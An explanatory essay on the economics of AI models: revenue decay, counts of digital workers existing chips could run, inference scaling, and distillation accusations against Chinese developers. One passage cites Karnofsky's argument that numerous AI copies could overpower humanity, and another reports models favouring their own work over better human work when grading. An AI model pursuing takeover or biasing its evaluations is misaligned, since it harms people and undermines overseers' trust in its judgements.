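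Anthropic says that each release cuts the cost of a task by 25–45%, according to *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026). If customers pay 25% less per task, they have to buy 33% more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue the same, and 82% more if they pay 45% less. So far they have bought more than enough to make up for lower prices. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so other growth, mostly in usage, must have added about $6.0 billion.

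Much of this growth comes from agents, models that carry out a long task by calling tools and checking their own work. They use many more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so spending can rise without any new users. Anthropic, for example, ran about 950 Claude agents for 21 hours to search biological data, and they used 210 million tokens. Even if every token were billed at Fable 5.1's output price, the search would have cost $10,500, or about 50 cents per agent per hour. Customers who would never have hired 950 researchers can afford that, which increases total spending.

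When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox. This happens only if there is enough useful work that was previously too expensive. Usage may not keep growing faster than prices fall, but Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers run into the 2040s.

### How long a model earns money

Customers switch to better models even though the old ones' weights don't wear out. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the previous six months. Armstrong concludes that a leading model is an asset with a half-life of six months.

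That is probably too short. Models more than six months old earned less than 20% of $16.956 billion, or less than $3.4 billion. The same models had earned all of Anthropic's $4.7 billion revenue in the first quarter, so their revenue fell by at least 28% in two quarters. The half-life of their revenue was about a year if the true share was just under 20%, and shorter if the share was well under that. The new models captured nearly all of the growth, which makes the old ones seem to have declined faster than they did.

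Most of these customers presumably moved from one Claude model to the next, so Anthropic kept their business. But a developer that stopped releasing models would probably lose these customers to competitors. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability, has a half-life of six to twelve months. Epoch AI expects new abilities to be widely available within a year of appearing in the leading models, partly because other companies publish open-weight models. Imitators who train on a leading model's answers also make that lead harder to keep.

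A short lifetime turns training from a one-off cost into a recurring one. If a model costs F to develop, earns money for L years and performs n tasks a year, then

average cost = F ÷ (n × L) + m.

A $1 billion model has to earn $200 million a year above its running costs if it lasts five years, or the full $1 billion if it lasts only one. This yearly amount, F ÷ L, is comparable to the yearly upkeep U of an expert system, except that Anthropic has to replace a model that still works as well as it did when it was new.

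This also makes a growing developer's accounts hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model. The next year, the model earns $3 billion above its running costs, and the company spends $4 billion training a successor. The company reports a $1 billion loss for that year, even though the first model earned three times what it cost to train. The loss is harmless if the successor does as well, but the company may not earn back the $4 billion if the successor fails or competitors match it within a few months.

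The earlier example of a doctor shows how much the lifetime matters. The education added only $5 to each visit because it lasted a whole career. If the doctor had to pay for the whole education again in each year of a 35-year career, it would add $175 to each visit. A large AI developer can afford to pay for training again every year only because its n is much larger.

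## Estimates of how many AI workers existing computers could run

The number of tasks a developer can sell each year depends on how many instances its chips can run. Several researchers have converted that capacity into a number of workers. A convenient unit is the digital worker, the amount of running AI whose output on a task equals that of one full-time person on the same task. The basic sum is

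digital workers = compute available per day ÷ compute needed to match one person's working day.

Researchers can estimate the number of chips fairly well from sales and company reports. They have much more trouble estimating how much compute it takes to match a person's working day, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in that estimate. Published estimates of the total range from about 100,000 workers to nearly two billion, though they don't all count the same chips.

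### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

One of the larger estimates comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower them by sheer numbers. He considered the first system able to do roughly any job that a person can do from a computer, and estimated that its developer could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

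A note to the post gives his inputs: 10³⁰ FLOP for training, and 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for running one instance. The division is

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of running time. The training compute could run 317 million instances for a year or 32 million for ten years. The first number is equal to about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age.

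The arithmetic is right, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the inputs. Karnofsky took them from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run each instance is a tenth of the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the compute used for the same training run could run only 32 million instances. He adds that using the report's central figures throughout would raise the count, presumably because training would then take far more compute.

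Today's language models provide a rough check on Karnofsky's figure of 317 million workers. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running, so the compute that trained a model on D tokens can process 3 × D tokens, whatever the model's size. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the same compute would process about 44 trillion more. If a digital worker needs 240,000 tokens a day, which is roughly how much a person thinks in eight hours, 44 trillion tokens would run half a million workers for a year without days off. To reach 317 million, a developer would have to train on about 9,000 trillion tokens, or use the equivalent compute for reinforcement learning. Karnofsky was describing a much larger training run than any so far, so his number doesn't apply to current models.

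In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that in the near future the chips used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He pictures the result as a country of 50 million geniuses. Five million instances at ten times human speed would be equivalent to that many working at human speed.

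Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* raises a practical objection to all such estimates. If a developer uses its training chips to run copies, it has none left to train its next model. Customers soon switch to newer models, so the developer could not do this for long.

### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could run on the chips it already had. It first worked out how many tokens OpenAI could produce in a day, once from the chips and again from the number of users.

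- **Chips.** OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100s and used some 480,000 of them for running models. At 5–30% of their peak speed, these deliver around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably took 100–600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
- **Users.** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens, and a quarter as many again for customers who connect their own software brings the total to 20 trillion.

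Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. It then used two approaches to estimate how many tokens equal a person's working day.

One method used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that makes 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

The other method was to count the tokens a model uses to complete a task. The research group METR measures how long software tasks take people and tests whether models can do them. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

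Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million AI workers, with a 90% confidence range of 400,000 to about 300 million. The task-based conversion deserves more weight, because employers pay for a repaired program, not the thinking behind it. But it covers only software tasks that the model can do. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would take, so the right conversion varies widely between jobs.

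The 7 million figure also covers OpenAI's total capacity, much of which the company was already using to answer ChatGPT's users. OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT, its main product, to put all 7 million to work on other things.

Older estimates divided the available compute by the computing power of a human brain, often guessed to be 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.16 × 10²⁰ a second, enough to match 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a factor of only 60 to 70.

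Part of that gap comes from working hours. The brain-based estimate counts brains that run day and night, while the token-based estimates count people who work eight hours a day. The 116,000 brains would therefore do the work of about 350,000 people, a twentieth of Epoch AI's 7 million. With Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP a second for running each one, the count would be 3.5 million, half of Epoch AI's. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

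Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny addition to the world's workforce. Epoch AI thinks they could matter much more if they all worked on AI research, because the leading AI developers together employ only about 10,000 people.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues clarified in November 2025 that, when they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. A supplement on chips, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how many AI researchers the leading company could run.

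Dean's detailed table lists 300,000 instances in early 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 by the end of the year, each producing 430. The summary instead gives about a million instances at 500 words a second, which would be 2.6 times as much text as the table's year-end figures. At Epoch AI's task-based rate for GPT-5, the table's figures amount to 0.7–7 million digital workers at the start of 2027 and 3–28 million at the end. Dean labels parts of the forecast a best guess, and the later numbers depend on the leading model shrinking from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable.

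All these workers use only 6% of the company's compute. Dean doesn't give them more because AI research also needs experiments, which take another 35% by the end of 2027. Beyond a certain point, extra researchers would mostly wait for chips to test their ideas on. Most jobs have a similar limit, such as laboratory space, customers or a manager's time.

Dean's calculation also shows that the number of instances a set of chips can run depends on how fast each instance runs. His example is a model with 10 trillion weights on 1,000 specialised chips. If each chip holds the whole model and serves 440 instances, there are 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second. If each group of ten chips shares one copy of the model and serves ten instances, there are 1,000 instances at 1,350 tokens a second. Each instance works 30 times faster, but total output falls by 93%, from 19.8 million tokens a second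 to 1.35 million. The extra speed is worth the lost output only when someone urgently needs the answer, or when each step of the work depends on the one before.

### Newer counts

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's computers could run 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI had estimated for OpenAI alone. It assumes that each worker generates 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 2.9 million tokens per eight-hour day, and that half of the capacity is kept spare for busy periods. At 240,000 tokens a day, the same chips would support about 82 million workers, so the number of tokens assumed per worker again affects the estimate more than the number of chips does.

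*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) gives a much higher estimate. Li and Bye started from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, because it limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips the memory would be enough for, then how many agents those chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33–171 million agents at once with the leading models. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

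These figures are numbers of agents, not digital workers. An agent that runs continuously works 168 hours a week, so 33 million of them would work about as many hours as 139 million people with 40-hour weeks. This comparison doesn't account for any difference in how much they get done per hour. Some of the chips will also sit unused until there are data centres with enough power to run them.

The length of each task has a large effect on such counts. While a model works, it keeps notes in memory on every token it has read or written, and it has to go through those notes again for each new token. Longer inputs therefore leave room for fewer users at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. That model scores close to GPT-5 on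 Epoch AI's index of ability, so it is reasonable to apply GPT-5's 0.8–8 million tokens per working day:

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 216 million – 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65–650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5–54 million |

The same chips can run 40 times as many workers in the first row as in the last. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 tokens, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand, so the lower rows are more relevant to agents that do a whole job. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens are text they have already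 read, so a high token count is weak evidence that they did much work.

### Better workers as well as more of them

These estimates hold the model fixed and ask how many instances it could have. A developer with more chips can also train a better model, which is why Epoch AI expects output to be proportional to I × T^c and so to grow faster than compute. To derive the formula, let f(T, I) be the output from training compute T and running compute I. Dividing T by x and multiplying I by x^c leaves output unchanged:

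f(T, I) = f(T ÷ x, I × x^c).

This holds for any x, including x = T, which makes output equal to f(1, I × T^c). Training compute is then fixed at 1, and with training compute fixed, output is proportional to running compute. Output is therefore proportional to I × T^c.

Epoch AI illustrates the case c = 1 with four models. Compute is in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Model | Training | Running | Total | Output |
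|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model D uses twice the total compute of model A and produces four times as much.

The size of the effect depends on c. In 2023 Epoch AI measured how well several techniques trade one kind of compute for the other. Training a language model on more data than usual cut running compute fivefold for about 16 times the training compute, which makes c about 0.6. Pruning, which removes the least useful weights and retrains the rest, cut running compute tenfold on the largest models tested for about five times the training compute, which makes c about 1.4. Overall, Epoch AI expected that developers could cut running compute about tenfold on most tasks by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. That puts c between 0.5 and 1, so doubling both kinds of compute would multiply output by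 2.8 to 4.

Each technique for trading training compute against inference compute usually works over about a factor of ten, and combinations reach perhaps 100 to 1,000. Epoch AI argues that increasing returns don't need an unlimited range, because if training and inference compute grow together, their ratio can stay within the range where the tradeoff works.

But the increasing returns must end eventually. If output kept growing faster than compute, the compute used per token would fall towards zero, and a model needs at least about one FLOP to produce an original token. GPT-5's 100 billion or more FLOP per token would have to halve about 37 times to reach that minimum, so practical limits will almost certainly come first. Epoch AI concludes only that the increasing returns should last for some number of doublings.

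Epoch AI also considers an imaginary economy in which AI makes the chips. K is the stock of chips, a share q of them does training, and all output goes into making more:

dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c and dT/dt = q × K.

Each time K and T double, the growth rate of K rises by a factor of 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. With c = 1, half the chips used for training, and K and T both starting at 1, the equations have an exact solution, T = tan(π/4 + t/4), and the number of chips becomes infinite at time t = π, which is impossible in a real economy. Epoch AI calls this a toy model. In it, chips never wear out, and a million workers always produce exactly a million times as much as one. It doesn't include factories, minerals or electricity.

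### Longer reasoning means fewer copies

Developers can also use more computing power to run a model instead of training a better one. Reasoning models do this by writing long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The extra tokens improve the answer, especially in mathematics and programming, but each instance needs more computing power.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, calculates that if a model needs 100 times as much compute per task to reach a given level of ability, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Karnofsky's 317 million copies would become about 3 million. Ord notes that one can also think of the instances as 100 times slower, in which case Amodei's geniuses would work at 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

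It also means that the first AI able to do a job might cost more than the person who does it now. Epoch AI's hour-long debugging task cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, while a software engineer would be paid $50 to $100 for it. If a harder job needed 100 times as many tokens per hour of human work, the AI would cost $100 to $1,000 for each of those hours.

Ord considers a case in which training improves models only slowly and most progress comes from longer reasoning. Even then, users can save long reasoning for the tasks that need it. And if prices keep falling about thirteenfold a year, they will offset a hundredfold increase in cost in less than two years. Longer reasoning would then mostly delay the arrival of cheap copies. The delay could be valuable, since Ord suggests that policymakers and safety researchers could use it to study such systems before companies could afford to use them widely.

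### Demand is growing faster than the supply of chips

The chips that could run millions of digital workers may not be available to run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Li later measured 4.6-fold annual growth in the capacity to run agents, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). This is faster than Epoch's estimate for capacity, but still well below its estimate for demand.

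Epoch AI estimated demand from software engineers from the usage of heavy users. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every programmer who uses AI daily used it that intensively, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000-token inputs, the chips in the table can supply 6 billion a second. At the growth rates from May, these programmers' demand would exceed that capacity in five months to three years. With 128,000-token inputs, the higher estimate of demand is already eight times what the chips can supply.

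Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing power doubles every nine months. The leading developers have been growing faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of the chips, their growth will depend much more directly on how fast factories can make new ones.

Epoch AI expects that a shortage would make large models more expensive and that they would go mainly to valuable work such as programming, while everyone else would use smaller ones. Because small models improve quickly, ordinary users might hardly notice. But a company that planned to hire a million digital workers at today's prices would face higher ones, partly because its own order would raise them.

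### A million copies of the same mistake

All the estimates treat a million instances as a million times as useful as one. This is reasonable if each has a separate job, such as answering a different customer, but much less so if they all work on the same problem.

Suppose a model solves half of a set of tasks. If each attempt were an independent coin toss, the chance that at least one of ten instances solved a given task would be 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. If the model instead solves the same half every time and never solves the others, because it lacks the knowledge they require, ten instances still solve only half and use ten times as much compute. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

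The same problem affects judgements. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million forecasters are worth ten. People who went to different schools and read different books make partly different mistakes, whereas instances of one model start with identical weights. Developers can vary their instructions or mix several models, which helps, but the models have often learned from much the same text.

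Identical instances also tend to have the same ideas, so somebody has to assign them different tasks. Dean expects developers to shift slightly towards fewer, faster instances in 2028 as the benefit of adding instances declines. But Epoch AI points out that millions of instances could learn from their work and share the results, which people can do only slowly.

Spare copies could also check one another's work, but models aren't very good at it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. The models tended to prefer their own output to better work by people. All six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

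OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A digital worker, by definition, matches a person on the task in question, so these agents don't count as digital workers on the other 54% of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

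### AI bills and wages

Failures also complicate the comparison with wages. At $1 to $10 against $50 to $100, GPT-5 was between 5 and 100 times cheaper than an engineer in 2025, but only on tasks it could do. An employer usually doesn't know in advance which ones those are. Let w be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of an AI attempt, v the cost of checking it and s the chance of success. If a person has to redo every failure from scratch, trying the AI first costs a + v + (1 − s) × w on average. This is cheaper than w when

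a + v < s × w.

For a three-hour task done by an engineer who earns $75 an hour, w is $225. If an AI attempt costs $15, then at the 46% success rate, trying the AI saves money when checking takes less than 71 minutes. At March's 23% success rate, the limit was 29 minutes. Making the AI free would raise the 71-minute limit by only 12 minutes, so for work like this, reliability matters much more than the price of tokens.

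According to OpenAI, median use of AI in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Tunguz reports that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from $14 in late March to more than $600 in mid-August, a figure Fortune (2026) also gives, and that the top tenth spent over $7,000. The November report gives a median of $2,400 a day at list prices. An engineer paid $50 to $100 an hour earns $400 to $800 a day, so the median AI bill is now three to six times that engineer's pay, although OpenAI's researchers presumably earn much more.

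This doesn't mean that AI is now more expensive than people for the same work. In August the research staff logged 3.14 eight-hour agent-days for every human working day, and a typical researcher ran four agents in parallel. Dividing $600 by 3.14 eight-hour days gives about $24 per agent-hour, a rough figure because it combines a median with an average. The 950 agents that searched biological data for Anthropic cost about 50 cents an hour each. Because hourly costs differ nearly fiftyfold between these two kinds of agent, the number of agents a company runs is a poor guide to its costs or output.

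Epoch AI guesses that running OpenAI's models costs the company about half of what customers pay, so the median researcher's $2,400 of usage at list prices might cost OpenAI $1,200 in chips and electricity. But when chips are scarce, researchers' agents use computing time that OpenAI could otherwise sell, so the real cost is closer to the list price.

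## Copying a model through its answers, and models anyone can download

Outsiders can get much of a model's ability without paying for its training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them. If the developer keeps them secret, a competitor can still buy the model's answers and train another model on them, a method known as distillation.

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a smaller or newer one, the student. The distiller sends the teacher many prompts and saves its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, the distiller throws out the wrong ones. The student then trains on the remaining answers as it would on any other text. Finally, the distiller tests both models on problems the student has not seen.

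Training on a teacher model's answers can be much cheaper than reinforcement learning, in which a model may write thousands of tokens and get a single score at the end. On hard problems, most early attempts fail. A teacher's solution shows the student what to write at every step, and someone else has already paid for the computing used on failed attempts.

### DeepSeek's small copies of R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 together with six smaller models that it had distilled from it. According to its paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the training set had about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems. The students were existing open-weight models from Alibaba (the Qwen family) and Meta (the Llama family). These are the percentages of problems that R1 and some of the Qwen models solved:

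| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

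The largest student in the table scored 87–91% as high as R1 with a twentieth of the weights. The smallest scored not much above the 25% expected from guessing on the science test. When DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, it did worse on all three tests than the distilled version (last row).

DeepSeek later put the cost of producing the examples at about $10,000. The cost of training a student is easy to estimate. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the 32-billion-weight model needed

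6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

That is about 1,300 hours on an H800 running at a third of its peak speed, or $2,600 at $2 an hour. R1 cost $294,000 on top of the $5.6 million for V3.

The comparison understates the full cost of the distilled model, though, because the $12,600 covered only the final step. Alibaba had already trained the Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3 needed. DeepSeek paid nothing for that training because Alibaba had published the weights.

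The student also does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, because it uses all 32 billion of its weights while R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. But it needs much less memory. The student fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, and R1 fills more than eight. DeepSeek's terms let anyone else distil R1 too (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*).

### Accusations and replies

Anthropic does not allow competitors to train on Claude's answers, and it does not sell access to Claude in China. It says that Chinese developers have trained on them anyway, on a very large scale. It made the first accusation in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and made larger ones later in the year:

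| Date of accusation | Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | nearly 29 million, April to June |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |

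The June figure comes from a letter to US senators, described in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), as reported in 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026).

According to Anthropic, the companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts, which it traced through IP addresses and account data. DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. It used others to have Claude grade answers, which provided scores for another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

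Besides distillation, Anthropic's September report alleges, according to 林, that over ten days Moonshot passed on nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests, most of them to Claude, and presented the answers as Kimi's. If so, some customers formed their impressions of Kimi from Claude's answers. This would not affect tests of the weights Moonshot has published, because other people can run those on their own chips.

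The accused companies have mostly said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it reported the June claims in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In September, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry sent outside office hours.

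*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy chief, alleged that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. A Moonshot executive had already denied that the company's K3 model was distilled and credited its new architecture instead. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who opposed the release of K3's weights, also said that distillation could not explain its performance. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable had come out only 15 days before K3.

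Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) dates Fable 5's arrival to June, so Moonshot had somewhat longer than that. This was still far too little time to train K3 from scratch, but possibly enough for a last round of training on Fable's answers. Researchers cited in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that the US had offered no evidence for its claims.

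China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including those in the US, distil models (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had already accused US AI firms of training models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal method and uses it on its own models, but objects to distillation without permission.

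Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check its counts. If the counts are right, the data was cheap. Suppose each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens of output. At $20 per million tokens, the later price of Opus 5.5, the output would cost $2.3 million, and the input would be extra. The collection would have 29 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in 2025. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, which suggests that people in the industry think distillation helps.

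### How much ability carries over

The number of exchanges indicates only how much data a company collected. The benefit to its model is harder to establish, since nobody outside Moonshot knows what K3 would have been like without Claude's answers.

K3's results are uneven. It beat Fable 5 in the evaluator Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). But British and US government testers found it well below the best models at cyberattack tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible, because a student learns mainly what the teacher's answers cover, and Anthropic tries to block requests for help with attacks. But a company that had put most of its effort into coding would get similar results, so it is hard to tell from the scores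 alone whether distillation is the cause.

*How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 4–6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Some of their apparent catching up may therefore come from training for known tests, whether or not they were also trained on another model's answers.

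### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Copies of published weights are exact, and anyone with suitable hardware pays only the cost of running the model. If one company charges $3 per million tokens for an open-weight model that costs $1 to run, another can offer the same model for $2. Customers have little reason to pay more, so competition pushes the price towards the marginal cost m. Of the companies selling access, only the developer has to recover the training cost F.

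The quality of these models is what matters to closed developers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's previous estimate was three months and 7 points.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka made a later estimate, on 3 December, using a different index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up when a closed model first matched each open model's score. K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Lags measured at launch therefore make open models look closest to closed ones. The best American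 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Government testers have found longer lags. In April, CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, CAISI's British counterpart found a lag of 4–7 months in cyber skills, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Three to four months is therefore a fair figure for general benchmarks but probably too short for specialised or unfamiliar work. All these comparisons leave out the leading developers' unreleased models.

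### Can a leader still earn back its training costs?

The case against easy copying is that it discourages developers from training new models. If a developer spends F on training and a follower reaches the same ability for a fraction of F, the follower can sell at a price that never repays the leader. A developer that expects this will not spend F, and then there is nothing new to copy. Ball objects to open-weight models on the grounds that they reduce the commercial return on frontier models and so slow progress. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this has already happened, because open models have reached the frontier and large-scale training no longer gives a lasting advantage. The measured lags contradict the claim that open models have reached the frontier, but a lead of a few months is hardly a lasting advantage.

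The lead might shrink even if nobody copied anything. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises work by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, who compared a developer with a fast-growing budget to one that always spends $1,000. The argument rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its training compute C. In simplified form,

error = E + a × C^(−k),

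where E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and k are positive constants. The rich developer's advantage is a × (C_poor^(−k) − C_rich^(−k)). However much it spends, this cannot exceed a × C_poor^(−k), and better chips and algorithms keep raising C_poor on the same budget. The advantage grows at first, but eventually shrinks towards zero.

But customers don't pay for lower prediction error itself, and a tiny difference in error could determine whether an agent finishes a day-long job. The researchers are also unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from synthetic data instead of imitating people.

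The other side says a short lead is enough to repay F. At its third-quarter revenue and a margin of 70–85% on running models, Anthropic would have $16–19 billion left over four months after paying to run them. Salaries and other expenses would take about $10 billion of that. The remaining $6–9 billion is close to what Anthropic spends on research, training and other infrastructure in four months. A four-month lead would therefore almost pay for itself even if every customer left when it ended, provided Anthropic had a new lead by then. Nicolas puts the median time between releases at Anthropic and OpenAI at eight weeks.

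Prices on OpenRouter give both sides something to point to. Nicolas collected these figures, except for the January share of spending, which follows from the others:

| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Average price per million tokens, open models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Open models' share of paid tokens | 32% | 70% |
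| Closed models' share of spending | about 90% | 72% |

OpenRouter's customers paid 4.3 times as much per token for closed models as for open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October, so they clearly don't regard the two as interchangeable. But for every million tokens sold on the site, open and closed combined, closed models' revenue fell from 82 cents to 16 cents, so total usage had to grow more than fivefold for them to earn the same amount. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most. Among companies, Anthropic and OpenAI took 86% of AI spending, up from 67% a year earlier.

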